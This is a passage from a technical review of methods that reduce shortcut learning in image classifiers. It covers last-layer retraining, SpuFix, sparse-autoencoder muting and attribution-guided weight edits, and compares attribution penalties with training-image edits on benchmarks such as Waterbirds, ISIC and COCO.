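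ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP, which was trained on different data, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, depending on the version. Carton images in LAION, a dataset used to train some CLIP models, have similar watermarks.

The fall in overall accuracy only partly reflects this shortcut, because a watermark also covers part of the object. The fall also depends heavily on the watermark's text. ResNet-50 lost 26.6 points with the chosen Chinese characters but about 6 with Chinese numerals or an English word. The gain on cartons is more specific to the shortcut, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so each picture counts for 2 points.

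Edits that target other shortcuts can leave the watermark in place. A background swap doesn't remove it because it lies over the carton. Style transfer, which repaints a picture with different textures, preserves the shapes of the watermark's characters and may make them more conspicuous. An attribution penalty doesn't discourage reliance on the watermark either, because the object mask includes it. Fine-tuning with the method of Chefer and colleagues slightly reduced reliance on backgrounds but increased the accuracy lost to the watermark by 0.7 points.

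### Last Layer Ensemble

To treat several known shortcuts together, Li and colleagues give each one its own final layer:

1. For each shortcut, choose an edit that changes it. On UrbanCars, one edit swaps backgrounds between the classes and another swaps the objects beside the cars. Keep the unedited pictures as a further set.
2. Pass all the pictures through one shared network, but train a separate last layer on each set.
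3. Train another layer, the shift classifier, to recognise which set a picture came from. If the shared network is also being trained, block this layer's gradient from reaching it, so that it doesn't learn features just to recognise edits.
4. For a test picture, combine the scores from the last layers, giving more weight to those whose training set the picture resembles.

With $z_d(x)$ the scores from the layer for set $d$, and $P(d \mid x)$ the shift classifier's probability for that set, the result is a weighted sum:

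$$z(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, z_d(x)$$

Suppose a sedan stands in a field. The layer trained on swapped backgrounds scores "urban" 2 points higher than "country", while the layers trained on swapped objects and on unedited pictures score "country" higher by 1 and 3 points. If the shift classifier assigns these layers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted score is 0.9 points higher for "urban", whereas a plain average would be higher for "country".

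On UrbanCars, the ensemble was about 91% accurate when both cues were misleading. The best method that used labels for both shortcuts reached about 89%, but its average accuracy was much lower. The ensemble needs no shortcut labels for training, but Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation images to decide when to stop training.

The next table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with only the last layer or layers retrained. All figures except the gain on cartons are points of accuracy lost when the cue changes. Values closer to zero are better for every figure, including the carton gain.

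| Training | Watermark added | Gain on cartons | Textures changed | Backgrounds mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark edits | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture edits | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background edits | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All edits, one last layer | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
| Ensemble, no shift classifier | 17.8 | 36 | 66.5 | 4.8 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

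Single edits have much smaller side effects here than on UrbanCars. The rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons amounts to three pictures, and background edits slightly reduced the overall loss from the watermark. The ensemble improved every measure, and the shift classifier made a large difference for the watermark.

However, these tests use the same kinds of edit as the training, which makes it easier for the shift classifier to choose the right layer. On ImageNet-R, a set of real paintings, sketches and other renditions, the ensemble reduced the loss of accuracy only from 56.2 to 54.9 points, and a single last layer trained on all the edits reduced it further, to 52.6. The method also requires someone to identify every shortcut in advance and devise an edit for it, which in ImageNet would have meant knowing about the watermark.

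## Repairing a classifier after training

Most of the methods so far train the network with masks or edited pictures. It takes less work to leave most of a trained network as it is and change how it uses the features it has already learned.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

The last layer of most classifiers is linear. It receives a list of features $\phi_j(x)$ and gives class $c$ the score

$$f_c(x) = \sum_j w_{cj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_c$$

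If some features respond only to the bird and others only to the water, setting the weights on the water features to zero removes the shortcut. This is the idea behind Deep Feature Reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced and which several earlier tables include for comparison:

1. Train the network normally, without group labels.
2. Collect a small group-balanced set, with equally many pictures of every combination of label and shortcut. Keep every picture from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
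3. Discard the last layer and train a new one on this set. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero.
4. Repeat step 3 with ten random draws and average the weights.

The penalty matters because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, while the balanced Waterbirds set has only about 500 images. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%.

The table compares the method with training the whole network to minimise the loss of the worst group. The averages weight each group by its share of the training set.

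| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| New last layer, training pictures | 90.2% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 90.6% |
| New last layer, held-out pictures | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Worst-group loss, whole network | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

With held-out pictures, average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both datasets. Reusing training pictures worked less well for the worst group because the network had already fitted the rare pictures among them, so their features differed from those of new pictures of the same kind.

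Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by leaving the rare groups out of the first step and using them only to train the new last layer. Worst-group accuracy was 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA. As in the earlier test with birds on grey, the network had learned useful bird features without pictures from the rare groups, but the last layer needed those pictures to give the features enough weight.

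The method also needs good features. Without pretraining on ImageNet, it reached only 53.9% in the worst group on Waterbirds, and average accuracy fell from 88.0% to 62.6%. On CelebA, it still reached 85.0% without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to the small size of Waterbirds.

Retraining the last layer can work even when the shortcut occupies the same pixels as the object. In one test, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its class in 95% of the training pictures, and retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%. The result depends on whether the network represents colour and shape separately.

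### Reducing background reliance on ImageNet-9

ImageNet-9 has about 45,000 training pictures and 4,050 validation pictures, and includes versions with objects on random backgrounds or on plain black.

Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted new last layers to its features. A layer trained on the original images was 92% accurate for objects on a black background but 86% accurate for objects on random backgrounds. The features were therefore good enough to recognise many of the objects that the network misclassified on misleading backgrounds.

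They trained two more versions of the last layer, one on pictures with random backgrounds and one on an equal mixture of these and the original pictures. To test all three versions, they gave each validation picture seven new backgrounds, including paintings and plain colours. The prediction stayed the same in 87.5% of cases with the layer trained on the original pictures, 92.4% with the layer trained on random backgrounds and 93.1% with the layer trained on the mixture.

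They also counted how often the prediction matched a random background's class instead of the object's, and found rates of 14.8%, 11.2% and 11.7%. The first figure is slightly higher than the layer's total error rate of about 14%, so the count may include pictures whose new background came from the same class as the object.

The mixture mostly preserved accuracy on the original pictures, with a small drop that Kirichenko and colleagues attribute to the loss of useful background information. Making the random-background pictures requires object masks. In this experiment, Deep Feature Reweighting trains on edited pictures with little compute because it keeps the layers before the last one fixed. SPIRE and Last Layer Ensemble can do the same.

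### When one feature serves both object and shortcut

A new last layer can only combine the features it receives. Suppose $o$ is the evidence for the bird and $s$ is the evidence for water. If the network has the features $h_1 = o + s$ and $h_2 = s$, the last layer can recover $o$ as $h_1 - h_2$. If the network has only $h_1$, any weight on the bird also puts weight on the water.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examined networks trained on images of skin lesions with coloured patches. Some units in the last hidden layer responded to the lesion, some to the patch or other irrelevant areas, and some to both lesion and patch. Deep Feature Reweighting removed many weights but kept some of the mixed units. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that retraining the last layer works by reducing the weight on shortcut units relative to object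 units, and that these two kinds of unit are harder to tell apart in vision tasks.

Information about the object can also be missing from the last hidden layer. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) tested pictures that combine a handwritten digit with a small photograph, where the digit was a perfect shortcut in training. Deep Feature Reweighting raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, well below the baseline network's 87.8%. The network trained with the shortcut still separated broad categories such as vehicles and animals almost as well as the baseline (96.8% versus 98.3%), so it had mainly lost finer distinctions.

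### Finding harmful features across ImageNet

Balanced data only help against a shortcut that is already known. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for features that can make a classifier predict a class when its object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds, and several networks label photographs of feeders as "hummingbird" even when no hummingbird is present. They give the same label to some pictures of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

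The search splits a class score into contributions from patterns of features instead of image regions. For class $k$, let $\psi_j(x) = w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$ be each feature multiplied by its weight. Principal component analysis finds the directions $v_l$ in which these products vary most across the class's training pictures. With $\bar{\psi}$ the average of the products over those pictures, the contribution of component $l$ is

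$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi(x) - \bar{\psi},\, v_l\big\rangle$$

The contributions add up to the class score, apart from a constant. A component can combine many units, which helps because a single unit may represent the object for one class and a shortcut for another. In a ResNet-50, all 1,000 classes share only 2,048 units in the last hidden layer.

To see what a component represents, Neuhaus and colleagues start with a grey picture and change it to increase $\alpha_l$. This requires an adversarially trained network, since an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise. For each class, they generate pictures for the 128 components with the most variation and keep the ten whose pictures the network most confidently assigns to that class.

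A person then looks at each generated picture, the five training pictures with the highest contributions and their Grad-CAM maps. If all of these point to something other than the class object, the person marks the component as a shortcut. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 components in 230 classes remained.

The repair, called SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the marked components $S_k$:

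$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k}\max\big(\alpha_l(x),\, 0\big)$$

The classifier assigned one photograph of a feeder a probability of 0.94 for "hummingbird", and the feeder component contributed 5.7 to the hummingbird score. Removing that contribution would reduce the probability to about 0.05 if the other class scores stayed the same.

SpuFix can also repair other networks without new labels. For each marked component, it finds the direction in the other network's weighted features that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the class's training images. It then removes the positive contribution in that direction.

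To test the repair, Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, a dataset of 75 photographs for each of 100 shortcuts. None of the photographs shows the class object. The shortcut score below is the average area under the curve for separating these photographs from test pictures of the class. A score of 1 means perfect separation.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
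| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 used in the search | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| EVA-G/14 | 89.8% → 89.8% | 0.919 → 0.925 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the ResNet-50 had previously classified some of the images it now got wrong correctly only by using a shortcut. For example, cropping had removed the puck from some test images of pucks.

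The improvement is much smaller for the other three networks. The test also favours the network used in the search, because Neuhaus and colleagues selected the photographs partly by that network's $\alpha_l$, the quantity that SpuFix removes. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate labels for things such as bird feeders, raised one transformer's score from 0.850 to 0.917, while SpuFix alone raised it to 0.859.

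### Muting units of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates features into a longer list of units, few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the original features. Its purpose here is to split mixed features into units that represent one thing each. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented in April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues use one to remove shortcuts:

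1. Train the autoencoder on the classifier's last hidden layer. With $h_i$ the features of image $i$, $\hat{h}_i$ their reconstruction and $z_i$ the autoencoder's units, the loss over $M$ images is

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\|h_i - \hat{h}_i\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_{ij}|\Big)$$

2. On a small set of pictures labelled for the shortcut, calculate the correlation between each unit's activity and the shortcut's presence.
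3. Set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero.
4. Reconstruct the features and pass them to the original last layer.

The labelled pictures can all come from one class, such as benign lesions with and without coloured bandages. Then a unit's correlation with the bandage cannot come from the difference between benign and malignant lesions.

The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled pictures in each of the four groups.

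| Dataset and network | Standard | Reweighting, 25 | Muting, 25 | Reweighting, 200 | Muting, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |

Muting is most useful when labels are scarce and the network is a ResNet-50. With only 50 labelled pictures, all from one class, muting reached 74.3% on ISIC and 81.8% on Waterbirds. Deep Feature Reweighting did better than muting on the older AlexNet in three of the four comparisons in the table, possibly because the autoencoder separated AlexNet's features less cleanly.

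Average accuracy also rose in every case, for example from 82.7% to 90.8% for the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with 25 labels per group. But the test set contains 100 pictures from each group, so rare combinations count as much as common ones in this average. Ahsan and colleagues do not report how much muting would reduce accuracy on pictures distributed like the training set.

### Using attribution to choose which weights to edit

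The methods above intervene at the end of the network, but the shortcut and object may already have mixed in an earlier layer. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) choose which layer to edit in each case. Their method needs at least one picture with the shortcut, $\tilde{x}$, and a cleaned copy, $x$. For skin lesions, they make the cleaned copy by covering the coloured patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture.

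The edit makes a layer respond to the marked picture as it does to the clean one. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, $k^*$ its input for the marked picture and $v^*$ its output for the clean picture, the new weights are

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The expression for $\Lambda$ is the exact solution for a purely linear layer. The matrix $C$ measures how strongly the layer's inputs occur, alone and together, in the data. Using it concentrates the change on unusual inputs, which helps preserve the layer's behaviour on common ones.

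For example, suppose a layer adds an object feature and a shortcut feature, each with a weight of 1. The features have values of 1 and 0 in the clean picture and 1 and 1 in the marked copy, so the layer outputs 1 for the clean picture and 2 for the marked copy. If the features are uncorrelated and the object feature's average squared value is ten times the shortcut feature's, the edit changes the weights to 0.91 and 0.09. The layer then outputs 1 for the marked copy and 0.91 for the clean picture. If the average squared values were equal, both weights would become 0.5, and the edit would weaken the response to the object as much as the response to the shortcut.

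To choose a layer, Yang and colleagues apply integrated gradients to every layer's features, with the marked picture as the baseline and the clean picture as the endpoint. They combine each layer's attributions with the direction of the possible edit, $C^{-1}k^*$, and edit the layer with the largest result. They then repeat the calculation until the two predictions are close enough or overall accuracy falls by more than a set limit.

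Yang and colleagues argue that the attributions in every layer sum to the same change in prediction, which makes the layers comparable. With their formula, a layer's attributions sum exactly to that change only if its features change in a straight line between the two pictures, which they generally don't. The choice of layer is still useful in practice. It matched the best single layer for 80% of the ResNets and half of the EfficientNets, although they tested only a handful of networks.

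In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments, about half of the training pictures in one class had an added logo. The next table gives accuracy before and after the repair, which used 20 pairs for these two datasets and 10 for ISIC. The last two columns cover only the class with the shortcut.

| Dataset | All test pictures | Without the shortcut | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% → 94.0% | 94.4% → 94.3% | 100.0% → 94.4% |
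| ImageNet | 69.0% → 68.9% | 81.3% → 81.3% | 91.7% → 83.3% |
| ISIC | 79.0% → 80.0% | 61.5% → 61.0% | 87.5% → 62.5% |

The repair removed most of the advantage that the shortcut gave and barely reduced accuracy on clean pictures. Using a single pair also helped, but it lowered overall accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet. On ISIC, the network stopped benefiting from the patches but became no better at classifying lesions without them.

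The choice of layer also mattered. When Yang and colleagues edited only the final layer of the ISIC network, 4.5 points of the shortcut's advantage remained, compared with 1.5 points when they chose the layer by attribution.

The gain on Waterbirds was smaller. Ten pairs raised a ResNet-34's worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 69.2%, with average accuracy unchanged at 87.7%. Minimising the worst-group loss reached 63.6% in the same comparison, but that baseline may have been poorly tuned, since Kirichenko and colleagues list 91.4% for the same method with a ResNet-50.

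### Data needs compared with full retraining

These repairs need much less annotation than most ways of training the whole network again.

| Method | Annotation in the experiments | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting, Waterbirds | Group labels for about 500 pictures used in retraining | Last layer |
| SpuFix, ImageNet | 13 hours of labelling, plus a second check | Class scores |
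| Autoencoder muting | Shortcut labels for 50 to 800 pictures | Features entering the last layer |
| Attribution-guided editing | 1 to 20 marked and cleaned pairs | Selected layers |
| Worst-group loss, Waterbirds | Group labels for all 4,795 training pictures | Whole network |
| AutoBackSwap, Waterbirds | Coarse masks for 287 pictures | Whole network |

The counts leave out some of the data these methods need. Deep Feature Reweighting and the worst-group loss also use group-labelled images to choose their settings. SpuFix and the autoencoder need training images or their features, without labels, and attribution-guided editing needs ordinary test images to check that accuracy has not fallen too far.

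A small balanced set is rarely enough to train a whole network. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds pictures, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. Fine-tuning all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network on the same pictures gave 89.3%. Accuracy reached 92.9% when they first learned features on the full training set and then replaced the last layer.

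With enough suitable data, full retraining can create features that repairing a trained classifier cannot. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on pictures in which an object's shape suggests one class and its texture another. A standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining the last layer on ImageNet pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with full retraining.

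## Direct comparisons of penalties and image edits

Accuracy figures from separate studies can't show whether attribution penalties or training-image edits work better, because the studies use different networks, masks and amounts of tuning. A few experiments apply both methods to the same task.

### X-rays with a reversed shortcut

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models with better attribution maps are also more accurate under distribution shift. In one task, a ResNet-18 had to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two collections. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. The validation and test sets reversed this link. A circular mask marked the edges of each X-ray as irrelevant.

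In the other task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had entered the patient from the front or the back. Here, boxes marked the signs of disease.

The researchers used the masks in five ways:

- Training only on edited pictures, with the pixels outside the mask in random order.
- The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.
- GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.
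- ActDiff, which penalises the distance between the network's internal features for a picture and for its shuffled copy.
- An adversarial method, in which a second network tries to tell from the features whether a picture was shuffled, and the classifier learns to prevent this.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) on the test set for models trained with and without a link between the shortcut and the label. "Overlap" is the area shared by the mask and the most highlighted pixels, divided by the area of their union.

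| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Heart: AUC, no link | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
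| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

Accuracy and localisation did not improve together. Shuffling the background gave the highest AUC on hearts but barely changed the overlap, and on pneumonia it raised the AUC but lowered the overlap. GradMask produced the best maps for pneumonia, but its predictions were no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues therefore doubt that attribution maps can be used to predict whether a network will generalise.

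However, GradMask did help on pneumonia. With standard training, the network scored 0.20, far below 0.5, because it relied on the view, which predicted the wrong label in the test set. GradMask raised the score to 0.49, which means that the view no longer dominated, even though the network had not learned to recognise the disease.

The masks may also have missed part of the shortcut. A circular mask removes the edges of an X-ray, but differences in contrast between collections can remain inside the circle. For pneumonia, training on shuffled pictures reduced the AUC to chance even when there was no shortcut. If only the sick patients' pictures had boxes, the extent of the shuffling could have revealed the label during training.

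The evidence that image edits work better than penalties is modest. On heart images, shuffling scored 0.03 higher than GradMask, but its results had a standard deviation of 0.09. The difference was clearer on artificial pictures, where the network had to tell whether there were one or two crosses and the position of a small box perfectly predicted the answer during training. After standard training, the network had an AUC of 0 when this link was reversed. Training on shuffled pictures solved the task, whereas both gradient penalties made training unstable and never reached the best result. The maps of the network trained on shuffled pictures still highlighted the box, although the box no longer determined its predictions.

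### Penalties with the wrong masks

A penalty may improve accuracy for reasons other than the content of the masks. Training with deliberately wrong masks can test this. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) describes such a control for visual question answering, where a network answers a written question about a picture.

The experiment covers HINT and SCR, two methods that encourage a network to rely on regions people consider important. If $S_h$ is the importance that people assign to a region, the control trains the network with

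$$S_{\text{irrelevant}} = 1 - S_h$$

so that the least important regions become the most important. Over five runs, both methods came within 0.3% of their results with the correct regions. Random regions produced similar gains too. The paper concludes that the methods work by keeping the network from overfitting to patterns in the language, such as the most common answer to a type of question.

In a review of this work on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Quintin suggests that training with random regions makes the gradients smaller and the network's output smoother. This is a guess, but it fits Heo and colleagues' finding that weight decay affects the gradient penalty's results.

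The same review covers VisFIS (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a reply to the negative result that combines attribution penalties with edited inputs. Its developers found that correct regions could help more than random ones. They report that predictions were more accurate when the explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were plausible and unfaithful.

The control doesn't transfer directly to image classification. In these question-answering tests, the shortcut is in the wording of the question, so a penalty on any part of the picture might disrupt it. In image classification, a shortcut such as a ruler or a coloured patch occupies a particular region, so a penalty on a different region should not disrupt it.

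### Pairs of objects in COCO

Plumb and colleagues compared SPIRE, their method of adding and removing objects, with five other methods on COCO. They found 13 pairs of objects with at least 100 test pictures in each of four groups: both objects, only the first, only the second, and neither. For each pair, they drew training sets of 2,000 pictures in which each object appeared in half the pictures. They varied $p$ from 0.025 to 0.975, where $p$ is the share of pictures with the context object that also contain the object to be classified.

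They kept eight pairs and dropped the five for which the network largely ignored even a very strong link. The results therefore describe how well the methods repair a shortcut that the network uses, not their average effect across all correlated pairs.

The other methods compared were the gradient penalty, CDEP, Shetty and colleagues' random removal, gradient supervision and feature splitting. Gradient supervision adds images with the object removed and trains the network so that its gradient points along the difference between each image and its edited copy. Feature splitting reserves half of the network's features for objects in their usual context and half for objects outside it.

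SPIRE had the highest balanced accuracy when $p$ was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. Most other methods helped only when $p$ was at least 0.9. When $p$ was low, meaning the objects usually appeared apart, feature splitting was the only other method that helped, and it helped only slightly. No method made much difference when $p$ was 0.4 or 0.6, because the link between the objects was weak.

Of the competing methods, only random removal and gradient supervision, the two that add edited images, substantially reduced the recall and hallucination gaps. But they lowered balanced accuracy when $p$ was below 0.9. Networks trained with either attribution penalty also failed a basic check. When the object to be classified was removed from an image containing both objects, they changed their prediction less often than the network with standard training did.

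To test whether the grey boxes explained SPIRE's good results, Plumb and colleagues used the same boxes in the two rival editing methods and dropped gradient supervision's extra loss. SPIRE still did best on balanced accuracy and the recall gap, while the other two methods did somewhat better on the hallucination gap. Both the choice of which images to edit and the look of the edit therefore matter.

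The comparison with penalties is less secure. Plumb and colleagues tuned every method on a single pair, bottles and people, at $p = 0.95$. They used the same penalty weights at every value of $p$, including those where the link is negative, meaning the objects usually appear apart. SPIRE calculates its number of edits from $p$, so it adjusts automatically. Some of the penalties' failures on negative links may come from using weights tuned for a strong positive one. This doesn't explain why random removal, which has no penalty weight, reduces the negative link but doesn't eliminate it.

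Feature splitting had the best average of the methods compared with SPIRE, so it was the only one of them included in the larger tests. There it had lower balanced precision than standard training on the full COCO data (44.7% compared with 46.2%), on runways and streets (47.8% and 48.9%) and on skin lesions (68.0% and 71.0%). Because the larger tests left out the gradient penalty and CDEP, the evidence for SPIRE's advantage over attribution penalties comes only from the small training sets.

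### Six ways to learn from a corrected explanation

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* describes these methods as versions of one loop, in which the program selects images, explains its predictions, gets a correction from a person and revises the network. The methods differ mainly in how they explain predictions and revise the network.

The study compares six methods on Decoy MNIST, which consists of digits with a grey square in a corner, and on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which uses pictures of clothes instead of digits. "Counterexamples" are edited copies of the training images, with random pixels in place of the square. RBR penalises influence functions, which estimate how changing a training image would change the network. HINT rewards attribution on the object instead of penalising it elsewhere.

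The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with standard training for a control with wrong masks. Each wrong mask covers a small rectangle that contains neither the object nor the square.

| Method | Attribution | Revision | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothes | Wrong masks, digits | Wrong masks, clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | None | 78.9% | 58.3% | | |
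| Gradient penalty | Input gradient | Penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | +3.3 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | Grad-CAM | Penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | −4.2 | +7.9 |
| RBR | Influence functions | Penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | −22.1 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | Penalty | 97.1% | 76.7% | +17.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | Grad-CAM | Reward | 96.6% | 58.2% | +4.1 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | LIME | Edited pictures | 98.9% | 87.7% | +0.3 | −1.2 |

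These results favour penalties much more. Networks trained without the squares reached 98.8% accuracy on digits and 89.1% on clothes. Networks trained with the gradient penalty matched both figures, and on clothes they did slightly better than networks trained on the edited pictures.

The gradient penalty also passed the control with wrong masks. Correct masks raised accuracy by 19.9 points on digits and 31.1 on clothes, while the changes with wrong masks were smaller than the variation between runs. CDEP failed the control because, on digits, wrong masks helped almost as much as correct ones, which added 18.2 points. The result of the control from question answering therefore has a counterpart in image classification for only one of the penalties here.

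Penalties also worked better than image edits when masks were incomplete. With masks that covered only half of the square, the gradient penalty still added 19.6 points on digits and 24.2 on clothes. Counterexamples, the edited images, added only 6.7 and 3.4, as the uncovered half of the square still revealed the label. The gradient penalty also needed only a few dozen masks, far fewer than counterexamples did. However, training on digits took 492 seconds with the gradient penalty, compared with 178 with counterexamples and 96 with standard training.

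However, a small square with an exact mask is an easy case for a penalty, and the study's grid search also favoured the penalties. The search covered weights from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and selected those with the best test accuracy, which were 10 or 100 for the gradient penalty and 1,000,000 for CDEP. Counterexamples have no penalty weight, so they had no equivalent search.

The skin-lesion results show why cleaner maps are weak evidence that a network relies less on an irrelevant region. With the Grad-CAM penalty, the share of the sticker area with above-average attribution fell from 35.2% to 0.9% on Grad-CAM maps, but accuracy on pictures without stickers stayed at 88.4%. Accuracy on a test set whose benign lesions all had stickers fell only from 93.0% to 92.3%. Either the network had relied little on the stickers or it still relied on them in a way that the maps no longer showed.

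The maps also improved most for the attribution method used in training. On digits, the gradient penalty reduced the highlighted share of the square to zero on gradient maps, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% on LIME maps.

### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

Dembinsky and colleagues designed a comparison to separate the effect on a network's behaviour from the effect on its maps. They pasted clothes from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10, after randomly resizing, rotating and moving each garment. The network had to name the garment. They added one of three shortcuts:

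- a coloured square in the upper left corner
- a type of background that tends to appear with a particular garment
- a colour cast over the whole picture.

The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. In one test set, it matched at the same rate as in training. The other test set had randomly assigned shortcuts, which matched 10% of the time because there were ten classes. The networks were a ResNet-18 without pretraining and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

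Four additions to the classification loss were adapted from VisFIS. Two edit the input, and two penalise a map based on the input gradient. In the table, $x_e$ is the garment on a plain background of average colour, and $x_u$ is the picture with a disc over the garment. $u$ gives every class the same probability, $\xi$ is the attribution map, and $E$ is the object mask.

| Addition | Family | Loss | Purpose |
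|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground-only training | Edit | $-\log p_y(x_e)$ | Recognise the garment alone |
| Hidden-object training | Edit | $D_{\text{KL}}(f(x_u), u)$ | Be unsure without the garment |
| Outside penalty | Penalty | $\lVert \xi \odot (1-E)\rVert_1$ | Lower attribution outside the garment |
| Mask matching | Penalty | $1 - \cos(\xi, E)$ | Make the map resemble the mask |

Foreground-only training raised accuracy with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the attribution penalties raised it by at most 1.6. The penalties raised attribution mass, the share of attribution on the garment, more than foreground-only training did, by up to 14 points on average.

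Foreground-only training helped most clearly with the corner square and with backgrounds strongly linked to the label. Hidden-object training rarely helped. Combining all four additions improved some results with the square, but often reduced accuracy more when the shortcut still matched the label. Results for the transformer followed the same general pattern, but it had less room to improve because it started out more accurate.

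No method made much difference on a version of the dataset without a shortcut. Foreground-only training also shows the network additional images, but if that extra variety alone explained its advantage, it should have helped on this version too.

The gain in attribution mass is partly built into the penalties. If the map is scaled so that its values sum to 1, the outside penalty is exactly

$$1 - \text{attribution mass}$$

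for that map. Training therefore directly optimises the measure of success. To see whether the gains went further, Dembinsky and colleagues used six attribution methods. The gains carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients, but less reliably to occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the picture.

They also tested the networks on the garment alone and on the shortcut alone. Foreground-only training most reliably increased the difference between the two accuracies. But this method trains on the pictures $x_e$, which are made in the same way as the garment-only test pictures. The test with random shortcuts is fairer because it uses complete pictures.

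### Why a colour cast is hard to remove

Foreground-only training removes the background but leaves the garment's tint, which matches the label in up to 95% of the training pictures. The network can therefore still use the tint as a shortcut.

The penalties have a similar problem because they do not penalize attribution on the tinted garment. Relative to foreground-only training, they did better on this shortcut than on the others, but their gains were still small and inconsistent.

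Changing the tint at random would break the link without a mask. The experiment doesn't include this edit, so its result for colour is evidence against using object masks on a shortcut that covers the object, not against image edits in general.

### Why faithfulness can fall as accuracy improves

Foreground-only training often lowered the Decaying Degradation Score, which measures faithfulness by replacing pixels in order of their attribution. With a 95% link between background and garment, this training made the ResNet-18 more accurate under random shortcuts and more reliant on the garment, but lowered the score for all six attribution methods.

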